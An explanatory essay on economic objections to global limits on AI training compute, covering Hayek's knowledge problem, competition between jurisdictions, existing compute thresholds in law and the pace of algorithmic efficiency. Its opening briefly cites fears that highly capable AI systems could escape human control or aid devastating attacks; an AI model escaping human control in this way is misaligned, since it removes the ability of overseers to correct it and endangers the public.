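# Economists' objections to global limits on AI: dispersed knowledge and competition between jurisdictions

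## What limits on AI are proposed, and what do economists object to?

Global limits on artificial intelligence are rules that governments would adopt together to restrict how powerful an AI system anyone in the world may build, or how fast they may build it. Supporters fear that systems far more capable than people could escape human control, or could help a small group carry out a devastating cyberattack or release an engineered disease. Two objections to such limits come from economics, and both are older than AI. The first is that no central authority can gather the knowledge it would need to steer something as complicated as an economy or a new technology. The second is that competition between governments is useful, and a single set of rules for the whole world would end it.

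Global limits on AI were a marginal idea until a few years ago. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text and noted that few people had tried to write one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that by the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly.

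### Training and compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training sets their values. A computer feeds the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures how far off the model's guess was, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls the result "grown more than designed". He is OpenAI's chief scientist and describes the company's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

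Compute is the computing work that all this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sixteen H100s, a common type of advanced AI chip, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would have taken the same sixteen chips nearly six years, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

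That appetite for chips is what attracts regulators. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- A large training run occupies a data centre full of specialised chips and draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it.
- Chips are physical objects, and a government can keep them out of someone's hands. It has much more trouble doing that with data, algorithms or a finished model.
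- Officials can measure compute, and developers can report it in a form that others can verify.
- A handful of firms dominate the design of advanced chips, their manufacture, and the lithography machines that print the circuits.

Compute also roughly tracks ability. Pachocki observes that over several years AI keeps becoming more intelligent as developers scale it to larger computers. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only the compute used in the main training run or also the compute used for later training and for running the finished model.

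### Four kinds of limit

The proposals differ first of all in the thing they would limit.

- A cap on training compute forbids any single training run above a set number of operations; the 2025 draft treaty puts the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A cap on hardware restricts the chips that anyone may hold or link together, and *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a scheme near to this, in which the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply and track 98.5% of chips through audited sites.
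- A limit triggered by measured capabilities stops development when a model's score passes an agreed line, as in Pachocki's proposal of November 2026, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, summarises: leading developers would stay below shared thresholds until they can monitor their models better.
- A standing authority that licenses projects would decide case by case who may go ahead, and the nearest current example is Pachocki's September call for mandatory safety bars on further development, with international bodies among the possible enforcers.

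People who agree on the kind of limit can still propose very different figures. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) works through an example with a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times the treaty's, and adds a ceiling of 10²⁰ operations per second on running AI. A limit on speed restrains training only if someone also monitors how long the machines run, because a cluster running at that ceiling would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours and reach 10²⁷ in just under four months.

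The hardware scheme has a deadline, because it assumes that in about ten years people will be able to assemble large amounts of compute that nobody can track. Its verification technology would take one or two years to develop. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the purpose is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

Pachocki's measure for a capability limit is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text it has never seen, with lower scores being better. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI published, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models score below 0.8, the range in which Pachocki says transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity arrive. This evidence is useful for setting a limit, but it came from building models that would exceed that limit, so an authority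 choosing the number in advance would have had to guess.

A licensing authority would need even more judgement. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describes a national version in which outside assessors with deep access to each company estimate the danger of its work, and the government requires every company to stay below, for example, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. The group thinks this would probably be the ideal regime if a government could run it well, but acknowledges that it would be more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials than a rule about compute.

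### Two objections

The knowledge objection is that no authority can collect all the information it needs to set a limit well. It would have to know what the limit will prevent and what will be lost as a result. Much of the loss consists of discoveries that nobody then makes. The people best placed to estimate them are engineers, doctors, investors and customers all over the world, each of whom knows a small part. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but could not fully put it into words or data, and some will not exist until somebody tries the thing in question. The authority will therefore choose a limit without some of the information it needs, and it may never learn that it chose badly, because the limit stops the trials that would have exposed the mistake.

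The competition objection is that a single global rule would remove two checks on bad policy. When many governments make their own rules, each can learn from how the others' rules work out. People, firms and capital can also leave a badly governed place for a better one. Economists call this exit, and the prospect of it restrains even rulers who take no interest in their neighbours' results. If a global rule were bad, its critics would have no better-run country to cite as evidence or move to.

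The knowledge and competition objections are separate, and either could be right if the other were wrong. An authority that knew everything relevant and set the perfect limit would answer the knowledge objection, but its subjects would still have no way out if its aims later changed. The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar worry in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government meant to draw dispersed knowledge together, in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to reach them. Yet he fears that solving the knowledge problem this way could make the loss of competition worse. Present forms of government seem to him too clumsy to manage a whole world for long, but a competent world government with bad goals could keep rivals from arising while civilisation declined.

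In the opposite case, a regulator knows very little but has power only within its own borders. The knowledge objection applies fully to it, but the competition objection hardly applies, because if it sets a foolish cap, its laboratories move abroad and everyone can see the harm the cap did. The same could be true of an international agreement that left some countries out or let members withdraw.

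A reply to one objection may therefore do nothing to answer the other. Better ways of measuring AI systems would help an authority that lacks knowledge, but they would not restore exit. Giving countries a right to withdraw would restore it, but a dangerous project could then move to whichever country had left, which is the gap a global limit is meant to close. The two objections overlap in one respect, since governments that lack knowledge learn partly by watching rival governments.

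### Who objects to what

The economist Friedrich Hayek first made the knowledge objection against central economic planning. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* applies the same idea to global catastrophes. It argues that top-down planning is largely ineffective and inflexible in dealing with them, and recommends decentralised decisions and innovation over "global government".

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, applies it to AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that precautionary rules "derail the learning curve", because people find better ways of doing things by trial and error. He goes further than the other critics on AI. He wants freedom to develop it to be the default under both national and international law, though he accepts that some uses, such as autonomous weapons and pervasive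 police face recognition, may need precautionary rules.

Thierer also objects on practical grounds. He expects rival powers to refuse to sign, and he doubts that anyone can control compute when people can do AI research at home on consumer hardware. His point about hardware holds for much research, but not for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips. Showing that a limit would fail also doesn't show that it would do harm if it succeeded.

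Objections based on competition have more varied targets. Hanson objects to strong government in general and world government above all. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that weak government may be a large part of why societies have competed so much, and that this competition kept their cultures adaptive. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, fears a world government that turns totalitarian. He argued on Econlib in 2005 that totalitarian regimes have had to live beside freer rivals, whose example weakens them, and that movement towards world government is the great political danger. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He added that nuclear war was the only catastrophe that gave him pause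 in the book he was discussing, which also covered AI. Someone who took the danger from AI more seriously could accept his 5% estimate and still favour a limit.

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, stresses exit, or "voting with your feet". In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that a world government would be almost impossible to escape and would no longer face competitors for business and skilled workers. He still supports some treaties. He praises the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which curbed the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, and thinks a few major powers can deal with most global problems by agreement. But he also claims that strong, centralised institutions of global governance tend to grow into a world state in all but name. A treaty on compute would not immediately create a world government, so his argument applies to AI largely through this claim about growth, and Hanson's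 and Caplan's warnings also depend heavily on it.

Roland Vaubel, an economist at the University of Mannheim, criticises harmonisation, the adoption of common rules by several jurisdictions, by examining why governments agree to it. Vaubel (2007), in *The Political Economy of Labor Market Regulation by the European Union*, considers two motives. Governments may collude, regulating alike so that none loses capital to another. Or a majority of strict countries may impose their rules on a laxer minority to take away its cost advantage. Vaubel finds that this second motive played an important part in European labour law. Boockmann and Vaubel (2009), in *The Theory of Raising Rivals' Costs*, look for the second motive in the votes of the International Labour Organization. Neither work is about AI, but if the argument is right, it applies to an ordinary treaty between states.

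The strength of these objections depends on the kind of limit. A government that plans an economy must decide what people will make, from which materials and for whom, and it needs up-to-date knowledge about nearly everything to do this well. Banning a poison requires knowing what one substance does to the body. Such a ban leaves other people's plans mostly unchanged, and even if it is worldwide, countries can still compete over everything else. A compute cap resembles the ban because it is one number that applies to everyone, but it restricts something useful for almost any purpose. The same chips can help design a medicine or a pathogen, and the 2025 draft treaty would have a technical body adjust the number as AI develops. It is therefore unclear whether such a cap is more like planning an economy or banning a poison.

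## What is the knowledge problem, and does it apply to regulators?

Hayek developed his argument against people who wanted to plan whole economies, so his examples concern bricks, ships and raw materials and have little to do with bans. The dispute began in 1920, when another Austrian economist, Ludwig von Mises, argued that socialist planners could not plan sensibly. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, a planner cannot tell whether a railway is worth the steel it uses.

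Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find prices itself by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. So both sides agreed that planners need prices. Hayek was mainly answering Lange and another socialist economist, Abba Lerner, in his best-known essay on the subject, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025).

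### Hayek's argument

In *Economics and knowledge* (1937), Hayek asked how people who each know a little manage to make plans that fit together. In his example of house-building, brickmakers and plumbers prepare materials while other people save up to buy. If there are bricks, pipes and savings for the same number of houses, everybody can carry out their plans, a state economists call equilibrium. Economists usually explained how a market gets there by assuming that everyone already knows everything relevant, but Hayek thought this was no explanation. He called the real problem the division of knowledge and considered it at least as important as the division of labour.

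Part of Hayek's answer was that people learn by trying to carry out their plans. A brickmaker who has made too many bricks finds out when they don't sell. But people are only bound to learn the facts they run into while carrying out their own plans, so a market can settle down while some of them still don't know things that would have changed their minds. He also admitted that economists knew very little about when and how this learning happens.

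Hayek used the idea to argue against planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a committee of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge. But running an economy also takes knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and official statistics leave it out. Statisticians must group things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to a decision. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide. Because that person knows little about the rest of the economy, they also need the information that prices provide.

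Hayek's example is tin. Suppose, to put figures on it, that tin costs $20 a kilo and a large mine closes.

1. The mine's customers look for tin elsewhere and offer more for it, and the price rises to $25.
2. Every other user compares the new price with what tin is worth to them. A can maker who can use a different coating once tin passes $22 switches to it. A solder maker with no good substitute would pay up to $40 and keeps buying.
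3. The can maker's switch pushes up the price of the other coating, and the people who were already using that coating start to economise in their turn.
4. At $25 it pays somebody to recover tin from scrap, which partly fills the gap.

The tin goes to the people who will pay most to keep using it, though hardly any of them know that a mine has closed. They would have responded the same way if somebody had found a new use for tin, and Hayek thought it significant that they need not know which of the two had happened. A planner who wanted the same result by command would need the can maker's $22, the solder maker's $40, and a similar figure for every other user of tin and of everything that can replace tin. The can maker may not know his own figure until the price passes it and he has to work it out. Hayek claimed that people move in the right direction, not that markets do this perfectly,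 and that the system works less well when prices are slow to change.

### Which version survives faster computers?

People who invoke Hayek may mean that knowledge is too scattered to send to a central authority, that there is too much of it for the authority to compute with, or that it does not exist until people trade and experiment.

Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. In a late essay quoted in the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and proposed to solve its equations by computer in under a second. Victor Glushkov had proposed a national computer network for planning to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the cost, equivalent to over a trillion dollars today.

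Hayek did not dispute Lange's point about computers. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he said that a modern computer should easily produce a prediction once a theorist has all the particular facts, but that nobody can get those facts. To predict the result of a ball game, for example, you would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, and a faster computer would not give you that information. So the claim that there is too much to compute is the weakest of the three, and Hayek did not rely on it.

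Computers help collect some scattered knowledge. Large retailers now record sales as they happen, so head office immediately learns much that only a shopkeeper used to know. Tacit knowledge is harder to send. People also have reasons to send false reports, and a planner with more computing power only processes those reports faster. A factory manager waiting for a production target has an interest in understating what the factory can make, and one who wants materials will exaggerate what it needs.

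The claim about knowledge that does not yet exist holds up best, because no one can send or compute such knowledge. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed. Israel Kirzner, an economist at New York University, argues in *The Economic Calculation Debate* that the dispute over planning helped produce this view of the market as a process of discovery, which is now central to the Austrian school of Mises and Hayek.

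The knowledge problem is an incomplete argument for markets, because it shows that trials are necessary, and a government can run trials too. Markets have the advantage that many people can try things at once without asking the same official, and that those who guess wrong lose their own money. Simulation can also replace some trials, so an engineer no longer has to build every wing to find out whether it will lift.

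### From planning to regulation

A regulator can forbid smelters to dump waste in rivers without running the tin industry. Even so, opponents of regulation have relied on Hayek for decades, as the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote for Project Syndicate in 2023. They argue that rules about products or prices hamper the process by which people adapt to change. This is plainly right about price controls. If the government holds tin at $20 after the mine closes, the can maker has no reason to switch and the solder maker may find no tin to buy. The argument is less obviously right about the rule against dumping, because the price of tin can still move and people can still respond to it.

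Kirzner (1979), in *The Perils of Regulation*, tried to extend the argument to regulation by looking at how entrepreneurs make discoveries. He thought regulation could go wrong even if officials were honest and well meaning. They may step in to correct a fault that entrepreneurs were about to correct, and they are less likely to notice a better arrangement than someone who would profit from it. Their rules may also block discoveries and create unintended ways to make money, such as bribing an inspector.

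The blocked discoveries matter most. On the usual account, the loss from a price ceiling on tin is the tin that known mines would have produced at a higher price. Kirzner adds a loss that no economist could have estimated, because nobody knows what went undiscovered. Someone hoping for a high price might have looked for and found an unsuspected deposit, or a material that works better than tin.

This makes the argument hard to test. A loss that nobody can observe might be enormous or nothing, and Kirzner's reasoning gives no way to tell which. The argument also applies to laws against fraud, which close off profitable experiments too. And it assumes that what entrepreneurs discover is good for other people, when entrepreneurs are alert to profit. Someone who finds a cheaper way to smelt tin by poisoning a river has made a discovery in Kirzner's sense, and the rest of us are better off if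 a rule prevents it. Few specialists have taken up the argument. Peter Klein, an economist of the Austrian school, wrote for the Mises Institute that he could not discern any influence of Kirzner's ideas on mainstream research about regulation.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, applies the knowledge problem to AI law. He mostly criticizes American state laws on deepfakes, automated decisions and "dark patterns" (interfaces that trick their users). He argues that to write the best possible rule for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand the sensors and the software. They would also need to know how much risk people in each place will accept, how they weigh safety against convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like.

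Nobody yet has some of the knowledge that regulators would need. Dickinson, who had recently bought a house, learned how much fire insurance he wanted only when he had to choose. Likewise, a law against deceptive political deepfakes will deter some people from making parodies, and no one can weigh the deception it prevents against parodies that were never made. When legislators act on a guess, they punish anyone who departs from it. Dickinson would rather rely on the general law of fraud, contract and compensation for harm, which courts can adapt case by case. He accepts that new technology sometimes calls for new laws, but he wants them to be rare, modest and general.

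I would not grant him the standard he sets.

He describes the knowledge needed for a rule that maximises welfare. No real rule does that, just as no real market allocates tin perfectly, and a rule only has to do better than leaving things alone. One of his examples illustrates a different problem from Hayek's. Scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, official advice has changed repeatedly, and drinkers don't know either. Leaving the choice to drinkers uses what they know about their own tastes, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has.

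Dickinson's argument is stronger when he points to research on the European Union's data protection law, including a study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues of the law's effect on innovative apps. Such research lets economists estimate part of Kirzner's invisible cost.

### How much a prohibition requires

The main reply to Kirzner and Dickinson is that forbidding an act takes less knowledge than directing production. An authority considering a ban only has to know whether the harm the ban would prevent, H, is greater than the benefit it would destroy, B, including the cost of enforcement in B. It can know this without knowing either figure exactly. If H is between 100 and 500 and B cannot be more than 50, the ban is right. But if B might be anything from 20 to 2,000, the authority can't tell, and much of the information it needs is scattered among the people who would have used what was banned.

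Lead in petrol was an easy case in this respect. Governments could ban it without knowing who wanted to drive where, because refiners had other ways to make petrol burn smoothly, and so B was fairly small. The harm from lead was a scientific question, and Hayek had conceded that experts may know most about such questions. He also accepted some prohibitions, including bans on poisonous substances.

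Hayek's Nobel lecture gives the reply some further support by distinguishing predictions of particular events from predictions of patterns. Someone who knows the rules of various ball games can soon tell which one they are watching and what sort of moves to expect, but not who will win. A prohibition may require predicting only a pattern. An authority can know that drunk drivers cause more crashes without knowing which driver will crash next.

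But the lecture also warns that people studying society tend to treat whatever they can measure as important. An official who limits compute because it is easy to count risks making this mistake. The advantage of prohibition also shrinks when the authority has to choose a permitted level, because it must then judge, at each possible level, whether allowing a little more would do more harm than good. Governments can make this easier by capping the total and letting firms trade permits, since the firms that can cut back most cheaply will sell theirs to the others, but officials still have to choose the total.

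### Harms that nobody pays for

Another reply is that prices don't reflect harms that nobody pays for. Suppose producing a kilo of tin does $10 worth of damage to people downstream of the smelter, and the smelter pays for none of it. If tin sells for $25 a kilo, someone who values a kilo at $28 will buy it, although its full cost is $35. Everyone has responded sensibly to the price, but the result is wasteful. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Given externalities, Hayek's account of prices still holds, but only for costs that someone in the market has to bear.

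Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, finds the same gap inside software companies. A developer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, and consider this a technical detail. A manager may know that the system's users are vulnerable. Neither puts the two facts together, and no price change would alert them. Gogoll's case is mainly conceptual, though it draws on several studies in which practitioners report knowing about ethical problems but having no workable way to act on them.

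This gives regulators only limited help, because if knowledge of harm is also scattered, an official in a distant capital will lack it too. That is a reason to begin with rules that reveal the knowledge, such as a duty to report accidents. Dickinson's alternative is for courts to make the smelter bear the missing cost by paying compensation. That works if the victims can show which smelter harmed them and its owner can afford to pay.

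### Could AI supply the missing knowledge?

Advanced AI might help central authorities if their problem is that they know too little. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that it will shift control towards the centre, in companies and perhaps in whole economies. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might be running cafés. Either headquarters or the managers own the premises and ovens, and the model compares how much effort each arrangement encourages. Owners are in a stronger position when they bargain over the profits, and people work harder when they expect to keep more of what their effort earns.

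Central ownership helps because headquarters can run the cafés together, which multiplies the return to a manager's effort by a factor λ. Local ownership helps because a manager who owns the café can still earn a share α of the return, between 0 and 1, if the deal with headquarters falls through.

The model divides the profits by imagining the three parties joining the business in every possible order and paying each the average of what they add. There are six orders. In three of them a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what he can earn alone. In one he joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two he joins last, when it makes no difference who owns what. Central ownership therefore gives a manager the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or more simply if

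λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters never has a weaker incentive under central ownership, so central ownership is better overall when this condition holds. If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone, joint control has to raise the return by more than 60%.

To include Hayek's point about local knowledge, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suppose that a café is worthless without knowledge of the neighbourhood's tastes, which only its manager has and cannot hand over. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café no longer helps it, because it lacks the knowledge to run that café. The gain from coordination therefore no longer counts in favour of central ownership, and local ownership is always better. AI changes this result by turning the manager's knowledge into data, for example from sales records or recordings of skilled staff at work. Headquarters can then hold both the knowledge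 and the ovens, so the original condition applies again.

The model also covers limits on computation. If there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them at a time, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must be above 12 to favour a headquarters that can handle ten cafés, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. So as AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, a much smaller gain from coordination is enough to favour the centre.

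Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of the market has grown from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The trend fits the model, but most of the growth came before powerful AI and may have other causes. These companies also buy and sell at market prices, which they can use to judge their plans, while a planner in charge of a whole economy would have no outside prices to consult.

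The model deals with knowledge that is too scattered or too plentiful, and mostly leaves out knowledge that does not exist yet. It takes as given how much each combination of effort and equipment will produce, so nobody in it can discover a new product like the Walkman by chance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local decisions may work better in times of turbulence and innovation, and that AI systems acting for many different owners would multiply the situations any central plan has to allow for. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy.

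A simulation from June 2026 shows how much a planner's results can depend on the information the programmer gives it. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, runs a planner and two kinds of market in the same invented economies, each with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner, which is not an AI, estimates what consumers want, with an average error of about 3%, and solves equations for how much each industry must produce to supply both consumers and other industries. If producing electricity uses up a fifth of all electricity, delivering 100 units takes 125. In the markets, firms respond to prices that rise when demand exceeds supply, and one of the markets also has extra protection against shortages. The program then scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, corruption and pollution. Lower scores are better.

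| Average score | Planner | Market | Market with extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten economies | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Five further economies | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The planner also won in 100 additional economies, and a search found no conditions under which it lost. Fernández Salguero explains why these results do not show that planning is better. The program assigns firms to industries at random and allows no new firms, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 industries have none. It gives the planner the true table of which industries need which inputs, as well as a summary of local information, and it sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. It includes innovation only as a penalty and does not simulate invention. It also barely tests the comparison in the title, between one centre and many overlapping authorities, because the planner is a single algorithm.

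A separate test in the same work penalises participants who exaggerate their needs, and it catches 91% of them. But it assumes that the auditor already has a fairly accurate idea of participants' true needs. The simulation thus supports Hayek's 1974 view that computation is no longer the obstacle, but does little to test the rest of his argument.

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, rejects the idea that AI can take over what local people know. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but can't list the cues. A company might train a model on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, using the kind of judgement the model is supposed to replace. This argument depends on a forecast about what AI will be unable to learn. The institute notes that the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who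 developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. Its argument about the Walkman is stronger because it would also apply to a very capable AI, which might think of better products to try but would often still have to try them.

Acemoglu doubts that AI could gather and process all the information a market does, and he thinks planning would be dangerous even if it could, because better information doesn't improve a ruler's aims. He argues that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to extract as much grain as possible while five million people starved. Acemoglu also applies Hayek's argument to the companies that build AI. If much of humanity gets its information from a few models, a market can centralise knowledge too, and governments may need to regulate to keep it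 dispersed.

A limit on AI poses a further difficulty because it may forbid the systems best able to gather the missing knowledge. The authority would then have to set the limit with the help of weaker systems.

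## What would an authority need to know to set a compute cap?

To set a compute cap, an authority must turn a fear about future AI systems into a maximum number of operations. To choose that number well, it would need to know how danger rises with compute, how quickly the compute needed to train a given ability falls, what people lose by not having larger models, and who could get dangerous abilities without breaking the cap. Researchers have measured the fall in required compute many times, with widely differing results. They know much less about the other three, and there is no agreed estimate of what people would lose.

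### The thresholds in law

Several governments have already set compute thresholds, but a developer whose model passes one may still train it. The developer only has to test the model, report on it or publish safety plans.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
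| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Notify the government and share safety-test results | President Trump rescinded it in 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10²⁶ | Get a licence to export the model | The Trump administration rescinded it |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California | Amended in March 2026 to match California |
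| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | The same, plus independent audits | Signed on 6 July 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |

The European compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can contest it by showing from a model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU's AI Office can also bring in a smaller model that it considers dangerous. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

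The American state laws use the compute threshold from the 2023 executive order, even though that order has been revoked. Their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a test that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes for Illinois. At the federal level, CSIS found only a voluntary framework, created in June 2026, for giving the government early access to models.

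The number of models these rules cover is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret. In May 2026, public estimates put three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and both figures are probably too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

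Many people in Europe already think that threshold is out of date. France and Germany want to raise it to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and the Commission can change it without new legislation. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, but in April it had still not committed to a new figure, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Regulators may have to raise a threshold that selects models for inspection as ordinary models pass it, but they would have to lower a cap meant to keep a given ability out of reach, because that ability takes less compute every year.

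### How closely does danger follow compute?

The best-known attack on these thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. She observed that neither the White House nor the EU had justified its number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also showed that small models can outperform large ones. Aya 23, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM with 4.5% as many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training a small model on a lot of text can take more operations than training a large one on a little. But Hooker also argued about compute directly, noting that better data reduces the operations a model needs, and that extra work after the main training run or while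 the model is answering a question can change what it can do.

She wanted to replace the fixed number with one that moves automatically to a chosen percentile of each year's models, alongside an index of several risk measures. That could work for choosing which models to inspect, but it would make a poor cap, because you can't judge whether a model is dangerous from its rank among this year's releases.

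Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the laws against Hooker while conceding much of the science. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with its abilities, and the abilities with the danger, but each correlation is only rough. If each were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy for risk" but still thought it the best initial filter, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Regulators would then test the models it selected and use the results to decide what precautions to require.

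Later events have supported parts of both accounts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so developers evidently still think larger training runs are worth paying for. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. That counts against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run, which they based on later training usually adding about 1%. Legislators kept fixed numbers but mostly gave themselves ways to revise them.

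Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a filter doesn't extend to a cap. They argued that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Mistakes also matter more with a cap, because setting it too low deprives everyone of the model instead of just giving its developer some extra paperwork and testing.

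*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds for pausing development because tests cannot reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. This is a fair reason not to rely on tests alone, but it doesn't help in choosing between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. People equally worried about unknown failures could pick either.

### How a cap loses its grip

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. After t years, a cap of K operations allows models as able as those that take K × gᵗ operations today. If K is 10²⁴ and g is 3, the cap's effective size grows by a factor of 27 in three years. Developers could then lawfully train models as able as those that now take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

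For some time, a common estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests of ability on a common scale and estimates about sixfold, though its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The latest broad assessment, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), estimates about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and fifty.

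| Yearly gain in efficiency | After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ allows what now takes | To stay as strict, the cap would have to fall to |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 50× | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The right-hand column is a bigger problem for a regulator. A single H100 chip can perform 10²¹ operations in about eleven days. If the cap had to fall tenfold a year to stay as strict as on the first day, the authority would be policing individual chips within three years. It would then lose the great advantage of regulating compute, which is that outsiders can spot a large training run.

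The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top score on any one test, so few tests cover a long period. Epoch AI adds that one of its author's calculations assumed every developer has equally good software, and that the true rate might be nine times slower if they don't. The existing figures also largely leave out improvements in later training.

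MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft treaty, has published a higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how the least training compute used to reach each level of ability falls over time. This is close to what an authority setting a cap needs to know, since a single training method that needs little compute is enough to defeat the cap. However, the 60× figure depends on the author's own judgement of how much weight to give each level of ability.

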